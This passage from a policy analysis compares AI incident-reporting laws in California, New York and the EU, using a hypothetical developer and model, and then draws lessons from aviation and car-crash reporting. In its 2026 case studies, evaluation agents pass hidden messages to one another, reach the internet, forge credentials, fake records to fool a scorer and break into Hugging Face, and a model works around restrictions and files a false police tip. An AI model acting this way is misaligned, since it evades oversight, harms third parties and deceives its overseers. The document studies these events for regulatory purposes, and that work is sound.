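| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
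| Both states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | On discovery of the danger | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | On awareness of the incident | National authority; AI Office for some providers |
| EU Code, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | On awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

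The event that starts the reporting period can matter as much as the period's length. Suppose a frontier developer hears on 1 June 2027 that its model may have caused a reportable injury. By 5 June the logs indicate that this is likely, and on 25 June an investigation confirms it. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the report is due by 8 June, because the logs support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, which would give it until 10 July. A regulator might disagree, but the statute doesn't define discovery.

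In the EU, who receives an incident report can depend on who built the product. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that run on a model made by the system's own provider. If Tarn sold a high-risk hiring tool built on Heron, it would report to the AI Office, which would pass the information on to a national authority. Another firm selling the same tool would report directly to the national authority.

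California and New York may both let developers comply by filing incident reports under an equivalent federal rule, if one ever exists. New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time, but California would not, so a developer could comply with California's law without telling the state what happened.

### What goes into a report

California and New York require their reporting forms to cover four items:

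- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it involved internal use of the model.

The model's name and version are not on the list. A developer would probably give the name anyway, and the offices could add a field to their forms. But a regulator needs the exact version to match an incident to a registry entry or a test record. Neither state's list includes the cause of the incident or the developer's response.

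The European Commission has separate reporting templates for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the draft for high-risk systems, which has five sections, starting with administrative information and data about the system. The template for general-purpose models followed on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its nine items match the Code's. The first seven belong in the initial report: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and anything the company recommends that the authorities do. The other two are an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved, and any related patterns found in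 monitoring, such as data on near misses.

Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's approach with two proposals. The first, the OECD's common reporting framework, has 29 criteria. The second, by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists five categories of information that a mandatory report should contain: the type of incident, the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context.

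| Form | How it identifies the system | Cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Not listed | Not listed | Only in the short statement |
| Commission, high-risk systems | EU database number, serial or batch number, software version | What went wrong and the likely cause; root cause later | Mainly harm to users |
| Commission, general-purpose models | The model involved | Chain of events; root cause later | The harm and its victims |
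| OECD, 29 criteria | Context of use, autonomy, other systems involved | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error | Groups affected, such as children or businesses |
| CSET | Documentation of the system, model and data | Detailed categories from the start | Severity, frequency and whether anyone can repair it |

These differences reflect a disagreement about what reports are for. A few lines and a telephone number are enough if the only purpose is to alert a regulator that something needs investigating. Researchers looking for patterns across hundreds of incidents need every report to use the same categories. But categories can also lead a developer to assign a cause too early, for example by ticking "human error" on the third day, and so blaming a nurse, before anyone has read the logs.

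Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission doesn't define an incident's end date. At the hospital, it could be the afternoon when staff switched off the assistant or the day, weeks later, when the last patient received the missed treatment. Their template uses the date the system returned to normal. It also lets reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and gives each incident an identifier that links the first report to later ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission's template for general-purpose models has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, although the Code requires all three.

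### Regular reports on internal use

Large frontier developers in California must also submit quarterly summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even when nothing has gone wrong. New York will require the same. Internal use can be risky long before the public sees a model, for example if a company lets the model write code for the company's security systems. A developer's published framework must explain how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

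The quarterly summary of assessments is the only regular reporting duty in the American laws that covers unreleased models, and it is fairly weak. Neither California nor New York specifies what an assessment must examine or how long the summary must be. On a literal reading, a company that did no assessment in a quarter would have nothing to summarise, though it might be breaking its own framework. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. In New York, the office has to agree to the change.

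The summaries are confidential. An earlier version of California's bill would have made risk assessments of internal models public, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The reporting portal accepts both the summaries and incident reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

### A worked case: stolen weights and nobody hurt

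Suppose that by March 2027 further training has taken Heron to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which makes Tarn a frontier developer, and that Tarn has signed the EU's Code. On Monday 1 March, Tarn's security staff discover that an intruder has copied Heron's weights to a server abroad. The file is about 500 gigabytes (250 billion parameters at two bytes each). Nobody knows who took it, and no one has been harmed.

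Tarn has nothing to report in California. The clause on weights applies only if there is a death or an injury. The stolen file may be worth more than $1 billion, and the statute counts intangible property, but a catastrophe also requires the model to have helped with a weapon, committed a serious crime unsupervised or evaded control. The model did none of these things, because a person took the file. New York uses the same definition, so Tarn has nothing to report there either, and the 72-hour deadline never starts.

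The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it requires a critical safety incident that poses an imminent danger, and the theft is not yet a critical safety incident. Even if the police told Tarn that the thief meant to use Heron in an attack the next day, neither state's incident rules, read literally, would require Tarn to warn anyone until the attack had hurt somebody.

If Heron copied itself to the server by deceiving Tarn's monitoring, the deception clause would probably apply. Tarn would then have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, even though no one was injured.

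California's whistleblower law has a broader definition, which in FindLaw's copy also covers the theft of weights if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but doesn't require the company to report anything. Tarn could therefore lawfully say nothing, but a security engineer there would have legal protection in going to the attorney general if she had reasonable cause to believe that Tarn's activities posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

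In the EU, the Code lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so Tarn has five days to get an initial report to the AI Office, until Saturday 6 March. Tarn can record that it doesn't yet know who the thief is or how they got in. It must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It's hard to say when the incident would be resolved, because Tarn can't delete the thief's copy even if it repairs its security.

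The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail. A reluctant company could therefore argue that a theft of model weights without further harm falls outside the Act, and that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the listed harms. The law firm Latham & Watkins included the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered. Signatories would be wise to report such a theft anyway, since the Code lists it and sets a specific deadline for it. A company that hasn't signed the Code could more easily argue that it doesn't have to report, unless the loss of its own weights counts as "serious harm to property". Similar doubts may affect other cases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act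 required a report of July's break-in at Hugging Face but may not cover future incidents.

The voluntary definitions also differ. The AI Incident Database could list the theft as a near harm if a journalist found out about it. The OECD's definition fits the theft badly because it covers harm from an AI system's development, use or malfunction, and copying a file is none of these.

California and New York have the timing of reports on stolen model weights backwards. A developer can't recall stolen weights, so a report is most useful before anyone uses them. At that stage, other companies can still check whether the same intruder has broken into their systems, and the police have some chance of finding the server that holds the weights.

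### Should near misses count?

The argument for including near misses is that they reveal the same weaknesses as accidents, without the victims. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Dixon and Frase would make reporting compulsory for all incidents and near misses, however minor. Small events can also add up. If the same error wrongly deletes an appointment at each of a thousand clinics, the result is a public-health problem that no single clinic can see.

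The main objection to requiring reports of near misses is volume. If one in a million of Heron's ten million daily uses nearly caused harm, Tarn would have to file ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year, for one model. That is about ten times the number of incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide in 2025. Officials would probably stop reading them. It is also unclear what counts as a near miss. For example, people could disagree about whether a filter that blocks a request for nerve-agent instructions has narrowly averted a disaster or is just working as intended.

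Lawmakers have mostly sided with the objectors. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, New York's earlier text covered incidents that demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm, but the state later adopted California's definition. Under the Code, a company must include connected near misses when it reports a serious incident, and must update its risk report if a near miss seriously undermines its case that the model is acceptably safe, but it doesn't have to report each near miss separately.

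That approach could go a little further. A few kinds of events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model escaping its developer's control, are serious enough to justify individual reports before anyone is hurt. These events should be rare, so reporting them should add little to regulators' workload. For everything else, a quarterly count by type would show regulators whether a problem is growing without giving them too much paperwork.

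### Fast or complete?

A fast report lets a regulator warn others while the danger continues, but the developer may not yet know what happened. A developer that must file within 72 hours may guess at the cause, or take engineers off the fix to write the report. A report filed after 15 days will be more accurate, but by then a stolen model, for example, may be running on a dozen servers.

Staged reporting avoids most of this conflict. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report severe security incidents in three steps. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes these in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Manufacturers send an early warning within 24 hours, an initial assessment within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that. They file through a single platform, which normally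 passes each notification to the relevant national response teams and to ENISA.

The Code also has staged reporting, though it allows more time, while California and New York have no stages. Under both states' reporting rules, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it but does not have to, so a company could file three vague sentences on time and never explain the cause. New York's 72-hour deadline would be much more useful with a compulsory follow-up a month later.

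Companies may also delay reporting because they fear a report will look like a confession. The Commission's template for general-purpose models states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal doubts this will hold in practice, and a regulator's assurance wouldn't necessarily stop a victim's lawyer from using the facts in a report.

### Who should report, and should they have to?

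People may be franker when they report voluntarily than when they answer a legal demand, and they can describe events that no definition anticipated. But the companies with the most to hide can keep quiet. California combines mandatory and voluntary reporting to a limited extent, by encouraging but not requiring developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier threshold.

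Dixon and Frase argued in 2024 for a hybrid system, with compulsory reports from some organisations, voluntary reports from others, and a channel for members of the public. The public channel matters because developers don't see every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those people weren't necessarily members of the public, but the figure suggests that a company relying only on automated monitoring would miss many incidents.

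Developers are especially likely to miss harm that occurs in someone else's product. Tarn, for example, might have learned about the deleted appointments from the newspapers. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven AI companies and found that six described explicit channels for reporting problems, but only two, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's, described explicit methods for tracing harm downstream. The companies may do more than they publish. Under the Code, Tarn would have to watch for news of such harm and tell the firms that build on Heron how to report incidents to Tarn or to the authorities.

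California and New York both accept incident reports from the public. Their offices must review reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public. Some discretion is reasonable, because a public form will attract minor complaints about things like rude replies, and most people can't tell whether a model has evaded its developer's monitoring. But the definition of an incident is poorly suited to public reports. For example, a patient may know that she missed her chemotherapy and that the hospital blamed its software, but she can't know which model was involved, how much computation went into training it or whether anyone lost control of it. Without those facts, she can't show that the incident qualifies.

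A better form would ask the public only what happened, when, and which product they were using, and leave the classification to officials. The rules could reasonably require more of businesses that deploy AI. The hospital and the firm that built its scheduling assistant knew about the harm first, and the firm also knew that the assistant ran on Heron. Requiring that firm to tell Tarn within a day or two would place little burden on it and would start Tarn's deadline much sooner.

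## Did the reporting rules cover the incidents of 2026?

The new definitions had their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California's law had been in force for six months, and the state's emergency office decided the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

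OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to attack a target program inside a sealed environment and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off several safeguards used in its products to see what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

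The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could use an internal service, which they all used to install software, to leave notes for one another and reach the internet.

OpenAI let three outside researchers from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had worked out a way to produce the answers within hours, but their written reasoning shows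 that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. The chronology in OpenAI's 26 August technical report is uncomfortable for the company.

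| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | At about this time, an internal team sees some of it |
| 27 June | Agents probe OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff trace this to the run and its message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the shared service, which has crashed | Security staff take it offline, but their leaders don't grasp what the message board means; evaluations resume on 7 July |
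| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and contains the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but nobody knows who is responsible |
| 19 July | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

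Hugging Face had also gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the unknown attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

Assuming that the models exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 operations, the answer depends on the four clauses of the state's definition.

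The clauses on model weights and on loss of control both require a death or an injury, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI described the event as a warning that today's models make "loss-of-control incidents" possible, but that description has no legal effect without a death or an injury.

The agents' conduct closely fits the catastrophe clause. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the statute lists. But the harm was far too small to qualify. Nobody died, and no published account puts the damage near $1 billion.

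The remaining clause, on deception, requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer. Agents forged administrator credentials that OpenAI's systems accepted, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained small faked records of what an agent had done. But the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". OpenAI could argue that fooling a program is different from deceiving a developer, but that argument seems weak to the extent that a company running tens of thousands of agents has to watch them mostly through programs.

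The clause also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets, and OpenAI called the agents' other actions unintended, so on a literal reading the exclusion doesn't apply. A broader reading might cover them, since prompting a model to pursue complex attacks with its safeguards off arguably encourages it to get around anything in its way. Even that reading can't cover what happened in May, when agents were in ordinary training and one of the first to attack the shared service was trying to complete a spreadsheet.

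Finally, the deception must show materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization" and a critical shift in the security landscape. A sceptic could answer that breaking into one company's servers is far less serious than a billion-dollar disaster. This condition is the hardest to settle because the statute doesn't define how much extra risk is material. Still, the deception clause comes closer to covering the attack than the state's answer suggests.

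### What officials and lawmakers said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. A spokesperson later told the outlet that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither quoted statement explains why the deception clause didn't apply.

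Mission Local summarised the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", a much broader exclusion than the one in the statute. If officials read the law that way, every escape during testing would be exempt, which would be a large gap. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that companies often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

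OpenAI probably filed no incident report. Mission Local wrote that the details came out "instead" through OpenAI and investigators it invited, but the office's quoted statements don't establish whether OpenAI filed a report, and such reports are confidential. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

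State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Legislature, 2025) lists later amendments that limited some categories of incident to actual harm, which may have been the decisive change. If loss of control was one of those categories, the attack would probably have been reportable under SB 53 as it stood that summer, before the amendments.

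### Would New York or the EU have required a report?

New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and copies California's definition, so the same arguments would apply, but its reporting deadline is shorter. Suppose the deception clause covered the agents' behaviour and OpenAI had reason to believe so on 27 June, when staff traced the message board. Had New York's law been in force, a report would have been due by 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face. California's 15 days would have ended on 12 July, during the attack. If the period started only on 20 July, California's deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI had made the incident public.

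It is less clear whether the EU's rules covered the incident. Its reporting duties apply only to models on the market, and the model behind most of the attack never was. But Greenblatt estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, so OpenAI couldn't say that the incident involved only an unreleased model. The harm must also be of a kind the rules cover. Intruders controlled some of Hugging Face's servers and took code and credentials, which may or may not count as "serious harm to property". Herbosch concluded that the AI Act did require a report.

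The EU's Code of Practice is clearer, at least on timing. It gives companies that follow it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, so a report under the Code would have been due on 25 July. The Commission could not enforce the underlying duty until a week after that deadline.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

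In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Police called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

No clause of California's definition covers the incident, because nobody was hurt and the model misled the police rather than its developer. The EU's list of harms doesn't cover it either, though it would have if the tip had led to something worse, such as the arrest of an innocent person. It is hard to argue that one piece of spam is a critical safety incident, but the delay is a problem for the reporting laws. Every deadline depends on what the developer knows, so a deadline may never start to run if nobody at the company is looking.

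OpenAI had the same problem. It already used automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but didn't run them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A shorter reporting deadline would not fix this gap in monitoring, and might make a company less willing to look for incidents.

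### OpenAI's request and California's lawsuit

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the state's AI law, which the company had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to protect their systems better throughout a model's development.

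The proposed definition covers the Hugging Face attack but may be too closely tailored to it. It doesn't clearly cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July, because no third party was involved. Yet agents with that kind of access might one day copy a model's weights or disable its monitoring. The definition would also exclude the false police tip, because the police website was open to anyone.

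Some people doubted OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Darren Kimura, a technology executive, who said that large companies could absorb the cost of such safeguards more easily than their competitors. OpenAI says its own new controls are expensive and delayed its research. The suspicion is reasonable, but it mostly concerns which companies the duty should apply to. California could exempt small companies with the revenue test it already uses for risk frameworks, but an agent that escapes from a start-up can do as much damage as one that escapes from OpenAI.

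On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the attack. The suit is therefore about the attack itself, not a failure to report it. So California can sue a developer over an event that the state didn't require the developer to report, but it learned of this one from the companies involved.

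### What voluntary disclosure left out

OpenAI published more than the reporting laws would have required. A California incident report is short and confidential, whereas OpenAI released a detailed technical account and gave outsiders about 1,300 transcripts. People interested in how AI agents behave in a group have learned more from these documents than from any compulsory filing so far.

OpenAI chose what to release and when. It announced its involvement on 21 July with preliminary findings (OpenAI, 2026). Three days later, Helen Toner, who runs CSET at Georgetown, said that OpenAI "should share far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The first statement described the main model as "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI clarified that it had never planned to release that model. OpenAI also said on 21 July that the agents were looking for test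 solutions, while METR later concluded that they were mainly after information about the scorer.

OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. The researchers could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security failure or the quality of the company's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR stated that nothing else important to the conclusions had been removed, except where indicated in the report. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised the work but said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when". OpenAI's own chronology gives part of the answer, but nobody independent has publicly checked it.

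Other incidents became public only because somebody else found them. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed case from May in which its agents had hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, California's law didn't cover that case either, or the unauthorised access to outside companies' systems that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed over the summer.

Companies may become less forthcoming after this year. METR acknowledged that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern influenced some of its editing decisions. A developer that saw OpenAI publish its mistakes and then face a lawsuit from the state might reasonably decide to publish less. It is therefore risky to rely on voluntary reporting for the most important incidents.

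### Would broader rules bury the regulator?

July's attack also illustrates the concern that reporting near misses would generate too many reports. If the breach by each agent on the message board had counted separately, one experiment would have produced about 1,200 reports. Legislative analysts expected California's emergency office to need perhaps a few million dollars a year for all its duties under the law, which would not pay for many people to read the reports. Developers' trade groups had already complained that the 15-day deadline was too rigid for incidents whose facts were still unclear.

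These are good reasons not to report every broken rule, but weaker reasons to require an injury before an incident must be reported. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of further incidents across all the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An office could read dozens of reports a year. The true number is surely higher, since METR saw only part of what happens inside these companies, but the figure doesn't suggest an unmanageable number of reports.

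METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate only the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A federal bill called FRONTIER would go further than the states. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill has four triggers for a report, three of which require no harm, and a 72-hour deadline. Ziosi argues that California must ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and treats the sorting of reports as a design problem for the state.

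One workable test would be whether a model had entered somebody else's computer system without permission. The attack on Hugging Face, the hijacking of the German website and the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed would all qualify, whether or not anyone was seriously hurt. An agent's note to other agents on an internal server, or a false tip sent through a public form, would go only into the developer's log. The test would still have missed OpenAI's best chance to prevent the Hugging Face attack, on 27 June, when the agents were probing only OpenAI's own network. A law would also have to count a model's escape from its test environment as an incident, even if the model never left the company's network.

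## What have reporting systems in aviation, cars and medical devices shown?

Other industries have spent decades trying to get people to report problems they would rather keep to themselves. American aviation protects people who report. The US car-safety regulator publishes most of each crash report but lets manufacturers ask to withhold parts of it, and the medical-device regulator kept millions of reports from the public for twenty years.

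### Aviation: protect the reporter, publish the lesson

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how these events led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

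The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, pays for the system but doesn't run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its role as enforcer would put people off, so it asked NASA to take the reports. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else with a concern can file one. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens next:

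1. Two analysts with long experience in aviation read the report within five working days.
2. If it describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA may send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
3. Analysts combine reports of the same event and pick out those that deserve detailed study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
4. They remove all identifying details and send the top strip of the form back to the reporter as proof of filing.
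5. They code the report using standard categories, check it, add it to a public database and destroy the original.

Fewer than 20 percent of reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA removes the names of companies as well as people (NASA, 2021).

Reporters also get limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA may still find that she broke it, but won't fine her or suspend her licence. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA hadn't found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Under the programme's terms, the FAA may not try to find out who filed a report. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities, and those reports get no protection.

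The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has received over 2.3 million in total, and NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Many of the resulting fixes, which NASA can't order itself, are small. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a patch of pavement for a taxiway. The reports also contributed to bigger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

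We don't know how many lives aviation incident reporting has saved, and NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen. Airlines also got better engines, simulators and weather radar over the same fifty years, which makes the effect of reporting hard to isolate.

The reports are a poor guide to how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to file. A pilot who fears a penalty has a stronger reason to file than a mechanic who noticed something odd. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports and mechanics filed 260, but that gap is weak evidence of who saw more hazards. NASA notes with its *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify the reports. The totals also rise and fall with the amount of flying. Reports fell by 39 percent in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

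### Could AI developers report near misses this way?

United's near miss is the best argument for a similar system in AI. Nobody was hurt, so there was no accident to investigate, but another airline's pilots needed to know about it. A developer whose agents escape from a test environment without hurting anyone is in much the same position as United, and this year's lawsuit against OpenAI gives that developer a reason to keep quiet. Immunity would make reporting less risky and would protect the developer if the event came out later.

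A legal duty to report may not be enough on its own. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. They suggest reporting works better when everyone wants to avoid the danger, or when the law adds a safe harbour or another incentive.

Anonymity would protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train frontier models. If NASA had received a nameless report in July about agents that left one another messages on a software-installation service, most people in the industry could have guessed the company within a few tries. The agency receiving reports would therefore have to promise developers immunity and strict limits on how officials use the reports. It could also publish only the lesson, such as "check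 whether your agents can write to the server that installs their software", since that is the part other developers need most and it reveals the least.

Anonymity could still work for employees, since a large developer has thousands of them. But an engineer who reports that her managers ignored a warning mainly needs protection from her employer. The FAA's kind of immunity protects licences, and she doesn't have one. She would benefit more from whistleblower protection laws and from being able to report to an independent body like NASA.

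The conditions for immunity would need rewriting too. The word "inadvertent" is reasonably clear when applied to a pilot who misheard an altitude, but less clear when applied to OpenAI, whose staff knew about the agents' message board before the attack and advised that the run need not stop. The five-year rule would also exclude a large company for years after its first violation. One workable version would waive fines for a near miss if the developer reports it within ten days and fixes the fault, but leave the developer fully liable for any injury.

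Under the current American rules, officials will never hear about most near misses, so they would give up few fines and gain a lot of information by granting immunity to companies that report them. The drawback is that companies would report everything to get immunity, including risks they had taken knowingly, so regulators would need the power to refuse it for recklessness.

A single report is more useful in AI than in aviation, because a flaw in Heron exists in every copy and Tarn could fix it for all its customers at once. But the cause is harder to find. NASA's analyst can call a pilot and ask why she descended early, and even if her memory is poor, she knows what she was trying to do. Tarn's engineer can describe which appointments Heron deleted but needs the logs to work out why. An AI version of ASRS should therefore require developers to preserve the logs, whereas NASA destroys the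 original reports.

### Cars: publish the crash, withhold the story

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order that requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 systems steer and control the speed, but the driver has to stay attentive throughout. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules, in force since 16 June 2025.

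A crash on a public road counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended.

| System | Result of the crash | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Either | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days |
| Automated driving only | A vehicle towed away | 5 days |
| Automated driving only | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |

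The five days start when the company has "notice", which can come from a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified it. California's AI law arguably lets a developer finish its investigation before reporting, but this rule does not. Penalties can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 amendment cut paperwork by adding the $1,000 threshold, dropping monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and ending most duplicate reports of the same crash, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

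A company can still avoid learning of crashes by collecting little data. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes a fatal crash in San Antonio involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't set up that collection to transmit crash data, and learned of the death two weeks later from a social media post. Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that is technically able to monitor its cars to be required to find such crashes. The same loophole exists in AI. OpenAI had monitors but didn't run them on the evaluations that went wrong.

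Late reports are another problem. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla in September 2025 after finding that the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

NHTSA decided in advance that companies may claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the driving software, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. A company must justify each claim and, in the narrative, bracket the words it wants to hide. NHTSA withholds that information until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

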